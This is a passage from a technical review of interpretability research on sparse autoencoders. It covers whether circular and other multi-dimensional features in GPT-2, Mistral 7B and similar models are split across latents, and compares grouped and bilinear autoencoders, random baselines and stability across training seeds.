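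In general, shrinkage leaves an error of size $\lambda$ along each basis direction in use. A new direction at an angle to the basis can correct several of these errors at once, which reduces the reconstruction error by more than the extra activation adds to the sparsity penalty. This holds for every direction in the subspace that is not already in the basis, provided $\lambda < t/\sqrt{d}$. If a dictionary of fixed size contains a basis and some duplicates of its directions, rotating one duplicate slightly lowers the loss, so such a dictionary is not a local minimum.

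The theorem covers one feature whose points lie evenly on a sphere. It assumes the best possible activations for every point, while a real encoder computes them with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Because the argument depends on L1 shrinkage, it does not show that training a TopK SAE favors extra directions. A real dictionary also has to represent other features, and each direction added to a circle leaves one fewer for them.

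### Groups as the unit of the dictionary

The subspace-aware autoencoder replaces single latents with $K$ groups of $r$ directions each. For an activation $x$, every group computes $r$ coordinates $p_k = E_k x$. The autoencoder keeps the $s$ groups whose coordinate vectors are longest, sets the others to zero, and decodes what is left:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k \in T} D_k\, p_k,$$

where $T$ is the set of active groups. The coordinates can be negative, so a group of width two is enough for a plane. Sparsity applies only to the number of active groups. Inside a group, a point midway between two axes costs no more than a point on one of them, which removes the reason to add directions.

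A group of width six could use all six dimensions for a feature that needs two. To discourage this, the loss includes a penalty on each group's rank:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{\dim} \sum_{k} \lVert D_k E_k \rVert_* .$$

The matrix $D_k E_k$ maps an activation to the group's reconstruction. Its nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly it scales each independent direction. Penalizing this norm pushes unneeded singular values towards zero, much as the L1 penalty does with unneeded latents.

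Dalili and Mahdavi consider a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, with one active group. They prove that if the penalty is small enough, the best solution sends almost every point to the same group, whose subspace is exactly the feature's. If two groups shared a circle, each would still have to span the whole plane, so the total penalty would be higher. They have not extended this proof to activations that contain several features at once.

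### Tests on known subspaces

The most informative test used artificial activations with 768 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of four features drawn from a set of 256, and each feature had between 1 and 16 dimensions. The researchers trained TopK SAEs and subspace-aware autoencoders with the same number of active coordinates. For each feature, they counted how many latents made up 90% of the SAE's contribution and how many of the subspace-aware autoencoder's groups it took to cover 90% of the feature's subspace.

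| Dimensions of the feature | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK latents, 64 active | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| TopK latents, 32 active | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| Groups of width 16, 64 active coordinates | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Groups of width 8, 32 active coordinates | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

With 64 active latents, the TopK SAE used about two latents per dimension, the number needed to move both ways along each axis of a basis. It therefore seems to have learned something close to a basis for every feature, with no extra splitting. It split the 16-dimensional features only when the budget fell to 32 latents for four features, as we would expect from the covering argument. It then also reconstructed them badly, explaining 47% of their variance, compared with 83% for the groups.

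This supports the covering argument but weakens the case against using SAEs for simple features. The circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B need two or three dimensions, and the TopK SAE handled features of up to 12 dimensions well at both budgets. But real activations may contain many more than four features at a time, which would leave fewer latents for each.

Groups can also span more dimensions than the features they describe. Another test used groups of width ten, and those for one-dimensional features had an effective rank of 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it. The rank of a trained group is therefore only a rough guide to the dimension of its feature.

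### GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi trained 4,096 groups of width six on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 20 groups active per token. They compared these with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had the same number of decoder directions (24,576) and 120 active latents.

One comparison measured absorption on a spelling task, where the general latents represent a word's first letter. Absorption occurred in 8.7% of cases with the subspace-aware autoencoder and 21.4% with the best SAE, even though the researchers scored each coordinate of a group separately. But when they halved the number of active coordinates, the BatchTopK SAE did slightly better, at 14.8% against 16.3% for the subspace-aware autoencoder.

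Another test measured absorption for ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, months and colours. On average, groups outside the main ones supplied 23.9% of the information about the family, compared with 46.4% for latents outside the main ones in the best SAE. This test treats a whole group as one unit, so it compares six directions with one.

In Mistral 7B, average absorption on the spelling task was 66.1% for an existing SAE and 25.9% for the groups. The SAE had 285 active latents per token, while the groups had 80 active coordinates. In the main GPT-2 comparison, average absorption on this task rose with the number of active coordinates for all four autoencoders, so part of the improvement in Mistral may come from having fewer active coordinates rather than from the groups.

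The researchers also tested whether the units that detect a family identify its members, for example which weekday a token names. A classifier that used one group of width six was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for up to six latents from the best SAE. But the test included only units that fire on at least half of a family's examples. It would exclude seven latents that each fired on one day, although together they would identify the day perfectly. When the researchers allowed 24 latents, the best SAE reached 86.7%, about the same as a single group, so much of the information is still available to someone who collects enough latents afterwards.

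At each point around the ring of months in Mistral 7B, the researchers recorded which unit contributed most. They found 12 different latents in the SAE but only two groups in the subspace-aware autoencoder. The 12 latents supplied 28% of the total activity among latents that respond to month names, while the two groups supplied 67% of the total among groups that respond to them. Within the main group, the averages for the months form a complete ring in calendar order. The benefit is that training has already grouped the directions. It does not reduce their number, since two groups of width eight contain 16 directions.

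Learned groups can also be too broad. One group in GPT-2 fires on days, months, years and seasons, although Engels and colleagues had found separate circles for days, months and years at the same layer. Another covers sports, championships and awards, which are related only by topic. Dalili and Mahdavi plot the months in the calendar group as a circle, but they fitted the projection to the months' correct calendar positions, so the plot is weak evidence that the group itself contains a circle.

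The groups also reconstruct activations less accurately. The researchers ran GPT-2 on the reconstructions and scored its predictions on a scale from 0%, for an activation set to zero, to 100%, for the original activation. The groups scored 98.7% and the three SAEs 99.6% or 99.7%, so the groups' shortfall from 100% was about three to four times as large. The groups had a clear advantage on absorption at equal sparsity, but not at similar reconstruction accuracy. With half as many decoder directions, groups with 120 active coordinates scored 98.5% for reconstruction and 25.5% for absorption in concept families, while a Matryoshka SAE with 30 active latents scored 98.7% and 26.5%, though the SAE's absorption varied a lot between training runs.

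### Could manifolds use up a growing dictionary?

If extra directions keep lowering the loss, a larger SAE might spend them on features it already has. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give to each feature $i$. If the feature occurs on a share $p_i$ of tokens and its loss with $n_i$ latents is $L_i(n_i)$, the total to minimise is

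$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

A feature that is either on or off needs only one latent, and adding a second does not reduce the loss. In L1 SAEs trained on a circle, however, the loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents. Adding another latent for a very common feature of this kind can reduce the loss more than adding the first latent for a rare feature.

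Two assumed power laws determine how many features an SAE with $N$ latents learns. The frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, so when $\beta$ is small, extra latents on the same feature remain useful for a long time. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of learned features grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, an SAE with ten times as many latents learns only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this shortfall. In one simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on or off, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

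Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real SAEs behave this way. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to cause the problem. Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. They ranked the latents of public SAEs for Gemma 2 by how often they fire, found slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula makes the slope $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would give a negative $\alpha$, which would not cause the problem. They also warn that latents may not match features one to one, in which case the slopes would not give a reliable estimate of $\alpha$ under either reading.

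The best argument against the problem comes from their experiments with features of varying strength, whose points lie at different distances from the origin. Extra latents stopped helping after about $2d$, or two per dimension, as in Dalili and Mahdavi's TopK test. The points in the cone-shaped weekday clouds in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B also lie at different distances from the origin.

This result seems to conflict with the theorem that extra directions always lower the L1 loss. With the best possible activations, the theorem would still hold for a mixture of distances, as long as none is too small. The conflict may come from the encoder, which makes a latent fire when its match with the activation exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold is low enough for the latent to fire on weak points in a narrow arc, it will also fire on strong points in a much wider arc, so narrow tiles are hard to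 maintain. If this is right, the theorem doesn't account for this obstacle to tiling because it assumes ideal activations.

If thousands of latents crowded onto one manifold, many would have nearly identical decoder directions. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in the SAEs for Gemma 2. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined closely, every such neighbour had stopped firing. The dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B shows that a manifold can take up more latents than it has dimensions, but not that manifolds fill a large share of the dictionary.

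### Latents that respond to a whole plane

Another way to keep a circle together is to change what a latent computes. In Dooms and Gauderis (2025), *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, each latent is the product of two projections:

$$z = (l \cdot x)(r \cdot x).$$

If $l$ and $r$ are the same vector $w$, the latent is $(w \cdot x)^2$, which measures how far the activation extends along $w$ in either direction. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the sum of two such squares, $(w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2$, is the squared length of the activation's projection onto their plane. This sum is constant on any circle around the origin in that plane. A single latent that computes it can therefore respond to every day of the week, and we can read the plane of the circle directly from its weights, without clustering.

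The decoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of numbers in the activation instead of the activation itself. An activation of 1,000 numbers has a million such products, but Dooms and Gauderis rewrite the loss so that training never has to compute them one by one. They also replace the L1 penalty with a measure of how unevenly a latent's activity is spread over tokens. Scaling the activity doesn't change this measure, so it does not cause the shrinkage that lets extra directions lower the loss under L1.

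*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a bilinear autoencoder on Qwen 3.5, an open language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Each latent was one squared direction in the first version, a weighted sum of a few in the second, and a weighted sum of any number in the third. Reconstruction improved with each version. At layer 18, five dimensions were enough to describe most of the second version's latents well. Among the paper's selected examples, one latent places uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place follows.

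The researchers conclude that multi-dimensional structure is common in the model. The better reconstruction supports this, but the latents have few dimensions partly because the second version allowed only 0.1% of the weights that combine directions to be nonzero. Without that limit, most latents used nearly all the dimensions available.

A latent with two directions identifies the plane that contains a circle, but it yields only one number, which is the same for Monday and Thursday. To see which day the model represents, we have to project the original activation onto the plane. The researchers also describe one such latent as enough to capture a circle, but it does not meet Bhalla and colleagues' stricter definition of subspace capture, which requires the latents to reconstruct every point.

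Bilinear autoencoders let researchers compare two dictionaries exactly from their weights. Dooms and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found that individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50%, while the subspaces spanned by the dictionaries agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. This fits the idea that a subspace is a more stable unit than a direction. But the 90% figure compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show that training recovers the same small subspace for any particular feature.

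### The reply from the side of SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues also want to learn whole manifolds, but they object to calling SAEs a failure. They argue that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, its latents must preserve the manifold's shape, though they may not arrange it in a useful way. Splitting the manifold across latents would then scatter information without destroying it. For example, decoding the ten character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku together gave nearly the original curve.

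Learning groups also requires the researcher to fix the number of groups, their width and how many may be active before knowing what the features are. No single width was best for both the spelling task and concept families. With 30 active coordinates in GPT-2, reducing the width from six to two lowered average absorption from 14.9% to 7.7% in the spelling task but raised it from 7.9% to 19.3% for concept families. Clustering after training can instead produce groups of very different sizes from the same dictionary, and the researcher can change the threshold without retraining.

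Retraining takes a lot of compute, mainly because the language model has to produce the activations. For Mistral 7B, producing them took about 25 times as long as the training computations on the same tokens. Large public SAEs already exist, including one with about 262,000 latents for Gemma 2, and a search can use them as they are.

Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that estimating one subspace may take fewer samples than finding examples for every latent in a fragmented dictionary. Their bounds alone do not establish this for a circle, the simplest case. Finding examples for every latent requires at least about 200 samples with 32 directions, 95% confidence and an error of 5%. Their formula for estimating the subspace guarantees success only with about 2.5 million samples in a space the size of Mistral's. The true requirement for the subspace is probably far lower, and the comparison becomes more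 favorable to subspaces for features with more dimensions.

A group is also harder to label than a latent. If we rotate the coordinates inside a group and adjust the decoder to match, the reconstruction stays the same, so no coordinate has a meaning of its own. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that their current interpretations often rely on manual inspection. They also had a language model describe what each group or SAE latent responds to and predict from that description where it would fire. The predictions were right 83.2% of the time for groups and 86.3% to 88.4% for latents.

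Learning a subspace directly does not show that the language model uses it, because the losses of both new autoencoders, like an SAE's, do not depend on what later layers use. Dalili and Mahdavi intervened on the month and weekday groups in Mistral 7B, but Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests of their latents to future work.

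## Does the dictionary belong to the model or to the autoencoder?

Researchers who cluster latents and those who train groups directly both rely on an autoencoder to find structure that is really in the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a dictionary canonical if it is unique (no other dictionary would do as well), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its latents breaks down into simpler ones). A dictionary would need all three properties to consist of the model's own units.

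A subspace search requires less than this, because only the span of a group of latents has to be right. Most of the evidence against SAEs concerns single latents, so we also have to work out what each result means for the span of a group.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

A larger SAE may describe the same things as a smaller one in more detail, or it may describe things that the smaller one misses. Leask and colleagues separated these cases with a method they call stitching. They added latents from a larger SAE to the reconstruction of a smaller one:

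$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in \text{small}} z_i\, d_i + \sum_{j \in \text{added}} z'_j\, d'_j .$$

Here $b$ is a weighted average of the two SAEs' offsets. If the reconstruction improves, the added latents carry information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the sum includes the same information twice, and the added latents should replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead.

In SAEs for GPT-2 small, adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction if the latent's cosine with every latent already there was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". On the tokens where it fires, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE is therefore missing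 some features, and no group of its latents can span them.

Other latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one at once, which suggested that they were combinations. To break them down, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It used about four of its 2,304 latents to describe each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with "E". When given the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

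The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. That is far more than chance, since the best four out of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But almost half of the variance remains unexplained, so the parts don't fully account for the latents. A meta-SAE is also pushed towards sparsity, like any other SAE, so its parts need not be atomic either.

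Combined latents are hard to cluster because most clustering methods put each latent in only one group. A latent for "Tuesday morning" would belong with both the days of the week and the times of day. Including it in the weekday group adds a time-of-day dimension to the group's span, but excluding it loses some of the activity on Tuesdays. A meta-SAE avoids this problem by letting a latent have several parts, and latents that share a part could then form a group.

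### Latents that absorb or mix features

Sparsity also leads to absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described. Suppose a model has one direction $p$ for weekdays in general and a perpendicular direction $c$ for Monday, both of length 1. On Monday the activation is $p + c$. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents to fire with a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. If the Monday latent instead points along $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, it can reconstruct the activation perfectly by itself with a value of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. The general weekday latent then no longer fires on Mondays.

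Anyone who looks only at the weekday latent will conclude that the model does not treat Monday as a weekday. Absorption does not change the span of the two latents, because $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ span the same plane as $p$ and $c$. Grouping latents by direction may well keep these two together, since their cosine is 0.71, but grouping them by joint firing will separate them. Absorption therefore does less damage to a subspace than to a single latent, as long as the group includes the latent that did the absorbing.

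An SAE with too few latents can distort a direction in another way, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. Suppose feature A is always active, feature B is active half the time, and the SAE has only one latent for both. If we ignore the offset, the direction that minimises the squared error lies about 32° from A, towards B. A weekday latent in a small SAE could similarly tilt towards features that often occur with weekdays, such as dates or times. This distortion does affect groups of latents, because when the weekday latents tilt out of the weekday plane, the subspace they span tilts too.

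### What the dictionary leaves out

SAEs always leave part of the activation unexplained. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, increasing the number of latents from 768 to 98,304 reduced the mean squared error only from 2.72 to 1.14. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well on average and still miss a rare feature. Suppose weekday names make up one token in a thousand, and the weekday circle accounts for 5% of the variance on those tokens. Missing the circle entirely would lower the share of total variance the SAE explains by only about 0.005 percentage points.

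Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed how many directions an SAE can miss by testing SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with the correct number active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. But a TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none but still explained about 67% of the variance.

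This test shows that a high reconstruction score is no reason to expect SAEs to find a rare circle. It does not show whether they would miss one, because the directions it used were independent. An SAE could also capture only one axis of a plane and leave the other in its reconstruction error. The weekday group would then trace a line instead of a circle, and projecting the original activations onto the group's span would not recover the missing axis.

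If we know about a variable, we can check whether part of it is in the error $x - \hat{x}$ by averaging the error over tokens that share a value of the variable and looking for a shape in the averages. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, decoding ten latents reproduced nearly the whole character-count curve, so little of that variable can be in the error. There is no comparable check for variables nobody has thought of.

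### What each type of encoder can detect

The design of the encoder also limits what a latent can respond to. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent fires when the activation's dot product with its encoder direction exceeds a fixed threshold, so it fires only on activations on one side of a flat boundary. If a model placed temperatures along a straight line, a latent could fire on the cold end or the hot end, but not only on mild temperatures. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a flat boundary can cut off an arc around any day, because each point on a circle is the farthest along some direction.

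A TopK latent fires when its match is among the $k$ largest, so its boundary depends on the other latents. If an activation moves twice as far from the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, every match doubles and the same latents fire. A TopK latent can therefore cover the same narrow arc whether the weekday signal is weak or strong, which is difficult with a fixed threshold. This may partly explain why Bhalla and colleagues found that the boundaries between weekday latents in Llama 3.1 8B depended on the type of SAE. The different sets of latents could still span the same plane.

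The choice of SAE can also change which latents appear to matter to the model. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that respond to a single word, such as a number or a name, because these are easy to match between SAEs. Removing such a latent significantly lowered the model's score for its word in 178 of 208 combinations of SAE and layer. But with LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama, the word returned to within a factor of two of its earlier rank 96% to 98% of the time. Removing latents from two other families of SAEs hurt the model's predictions more. Changing only the activation function produced a difference in the opposite direction, so Cho and colleagues suspect that other parts of the training recipe explain the difference between families.

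If several latents carry the same information, removing one will have little effect even when the information is essential. This is a reason to remove a whole subspace instead, although a subspace built from an incomplete group of latents could miss some of the redundant ones.

### Random models and random directions

A more basic worry is that SAEs would produce convincing latents from almost any activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) randomised the weights of Pythia models of many sizes in several ways, then trained SAEs on them. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs for the trained models, both on reconstruction and on how well a language model could explain their latents. Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores do not guarantee that an SAE has recovered anything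 the model learned.

An SAE can find explainable latents even in a random transformer, because the transformer still receives real text. If it assigns each token a random vector, the SAE can learn one latent for "Monday" and another for "Tuesday", and a collection of such latents could pass for a weekday group. But random vectors would put the days in the right order around a circle only by chance. Ignoring starting point and direction, seven points have 360 possible orders, so the chance is one in 360. For the months, it is about one in 20 million. The ordered circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B are therefore good evidence of something the models learned. Comparing with a random transformer matters more for groups with no known order, such as the "epistemic uncertainty" manifold that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama.

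Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they did the same with the encoder directions. In a third, the decoder directions could turn by at most 37° from their random starting points (a cosine of at least 0.8). The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as a profession or a language, from one latent or five. Editing measures whether swapping latents between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" changes one fact about the city without changing the others.

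| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The third baseline also scored 0.88 for how well a language model could explain its latents, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on the usual scores do not prove that an SAE has found meaningful features, and they present this as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general. But their summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. In their tests over several layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better at probing with one latent in 21 of 30 comparisons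 and at editing in 20 of 30. A latent in the third baseline is also not close to random in every sense, because it can turn far enough to have a cosine of about 0.6 with any direction it needs to represent.

Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that latents might be meaningful in groups even if they are not meaningful individually. They reply that with five latents the best baseline is still only 3% to 8% behind the trained SAE. But at layer 12 the trained SAE's lead over every baseline in the table grows when the classifier can use five latents instead of one, as we would expect if training helped groups more than single latents. The results at layer 19 are mixed. The test also doesn't suit the question well, because it picks the five latents that best predict a concept, and these need not have similar directions, fire together or describe one variable.

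The baselines affect each way of forming groups differently. Among 73,728 uniformly random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the highest cosine between any two would be about 0.13. Clustering them at a threshold of 0.5, which Engels and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, would find no groups, so clusters of similar directions come from training. The random-encoder baseline is more troubling. If the activations contain a weekday circle, the match between a random encoder direction and a point on the circle rises and falls smoothly as the point moves around it. Random latents could therefore divide the circle between them and reproduce it in their combined output, even though only the circle would belong to the model.

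### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

If a dictionary consists of the model's own units, training the SAE again should give the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

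Only 42% of the latents were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each were still missing from all the others. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared only 30%. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but many unshared ones also had good explanations, so a single SAE probably misses some interpretable latents.

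Absorption could contribute to these differences, since it may be random which latent absorbs which. Paulo and Belrose doubt that it is the main cause, because the changes in sparsity and training time that increase absorption also make SAEs agree more. The sparsity part of this argument is uncertain, because in Dalili and Mahdavi's experiments on GPT-2, average absorption rose with the number of active latents, and SAEs with more active latents agree less.

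Latents may also differ between runs because they keep some of their random starting direction. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 10% of training, when the reconstruction was already nearly as good as it would get, many decoder directions still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their starting points. If two latents from different runs stayed that close to their starting points, their cosine could not be much above 0.4, even if both had turned as far as possible towards the same feature, so they would count as different latents.

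*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured stability more precisely by training 96 TopK SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2. It used a looser rule, counting a latent as reappearing in another SAE if any latent there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on up to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

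Stability depends strongly on the type of SAE. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty and with a similar number of active latents, 81% of latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, although these SAEs explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Because stability depends partly on how the SAE is trained, it does not directly measure how much of the dictionary comes from the model.

The unstable latents also fired less often than the stable ones, and their explanations were mostly about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Removing a set of them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though some of the latents still had good explanations. Checking agreement between runs can therefore reveal a failure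 that explanation scores don't.

### Can the span survive when the latents change?

Bhalla and colleagues offer a less damaging explanation for the instability. If a concept lies on a manifold, each training run may tile it with different latents. The latents would then look unstable individually, even though their span stayed the same.

For simple shapes, however, this explanation does not fit the way researchers measure stability, because a well-tiled circle or curve should look stable by those measures. Suppose two SAEs each spread seven latents evenly around the weekday circle, and one set happens to be rotated relative to the other. Every latent in the first SAE is within 25.7° of one in the second, so their cosine is at least 0.90 and both rules count them as the same. Even with four latents per circle, the cosine would be at least 0.707. If ten latents cover 150 character counts on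 the simplified five-dimensional curve from the account of Haiku, each is at most 7.5 counts from a latent in another run, and the cosine is again at least about 0.90.

Different tilings could cause instability in features that fill more dimensions. On a sphere in six dimensions, only about 4% of directions have a cosine of at least 0.7 with a given latent. If each SAE had 12 latents for such a feature, two per dimension, a randomly placed latent would have a match in another run at most about half the time. Bhalla and colleagues' explanation therefore fits features with many dimensions better than the circles that popularized the idea of feature manifolds.

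Gerasimov and colleagues pooled all the unstable latents of each SAE and found the dimensions in which their directions varied most. These dimensions described the unstable latents of another SAE almost as well as those of the SAE they came from. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE worked about as well in another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that unstable latents are often different ways of dividing up a shared region of the activation space.

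But this region is very large. The unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would account for 59% of any set of random directions. So the unstable latents as a whole occupy a similar part of the space in each run, but this doesn't show whether any small group of them keeps its span.

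The same paper includes a small artificial example that comes closer. The researchers placed 80 directions freely in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane, then trained several TopK SAEs on sums of eight directions. The 80 free directions reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The spans of the unstable latents were more alike than chance would predict. A crowded plane can therefore cause instability, but probably not through different tilings alone. If the SAEs had simply spread their latents around the plane, almost all of those latents would have found a match. The low rate suggests that many latents pointed partly out of the plane, which would mean their span was wrong too.

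Comparisons of whole dictionaries give mixed results. Dooms and colleagues' bilinear dictionaries had closely matching subspaces when their sparsity penalties were similar. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares how latents are arranged relative to each other in two SAEs trained on Pythia 70M with different seeds. SAEs for the same layer had an average similarity of only 0.376, on a scale where an SAE compared with itself scores 1.

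### Removing a subspace and training again

Stronger evidence that a subspace belongs to the model comes from latents that researchers had suspected of being artifacts. SAEs are trained to be sparse, yet some of their latents are "dense" and fire on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the span of an SAE's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the span of an equal number of latents that fire less often, the new SAE learned dense latents again. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

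If the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of its input, they should have reappeared even after their subspace was removed from the activations. So they must reflect something in that subspace. The control is imperfect, because the dense latents' subspace probably contains much more of the variance than the control subspace, so removing it changes the activations more. The experiment also doesn't show that each dense latent is a separate unit.

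Most of the latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Each pair describes one line, but clustering by direction or by joint firing would separate the two latents.

Some of these lines have clear roles, such as tracking how far the current token is from the start of the sentence. Others have no fixed meaning. In one text, the two sides of a line seemed to stand for facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another for healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one side or the other and had a language model judge which side the resulting text resembled. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the judgement was uncertain in only 2% to 5% of cases when the examples for comparison came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A subspace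 can therefore be a real part of the model even if no single label describes it.

### A direct test for small groups

To test Bhalla and colleagues' explanation for a group such as the days of the week, one would train several SAEs that differ only in their seed, form groups in each, and compare the spans of groups that correspond. The groups should be matched by the tokens they fire on, because matching them by direction would make their spans similar by design. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two matched groups of $k$ dimensions, their overlap is

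$$\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_A^\top U_B \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the spans are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random planes in GPT-2's 768 dimensions it averages 2/768, or about 0.003, so a high value would be hard to explain by chance. The comparison would need a stricter baseline as well, such as groups of the same size that fire on other calendar words, since real latents crowd into some dimensions more than others.

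High overlap between groups whose latents differ would support Bhalla and colleagues. If the overlap were low, even the plane would depend on the training run. No published study seems to have made this comparison for small groups, but most of the material for it exists. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, where Engels and colleagues found the circles for days, months and years.

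## Is a group of latents more than a set of separate detectors?

Three unrelated latents that never fire together can look like one feature, because they decode to a cloud of points with three arms, which a triangle fits well. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for triangles and tetrahedra in an SAE and compared the groups of latents that formed them with random groups. A theory about what a good predictor has to keep track of gives a reason to look for these shapes.

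### Belief states

A hidden Markov model generates text by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a token with each move. A three-state example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and starts again. Someone who sees only the digits has to infer which step comes next.

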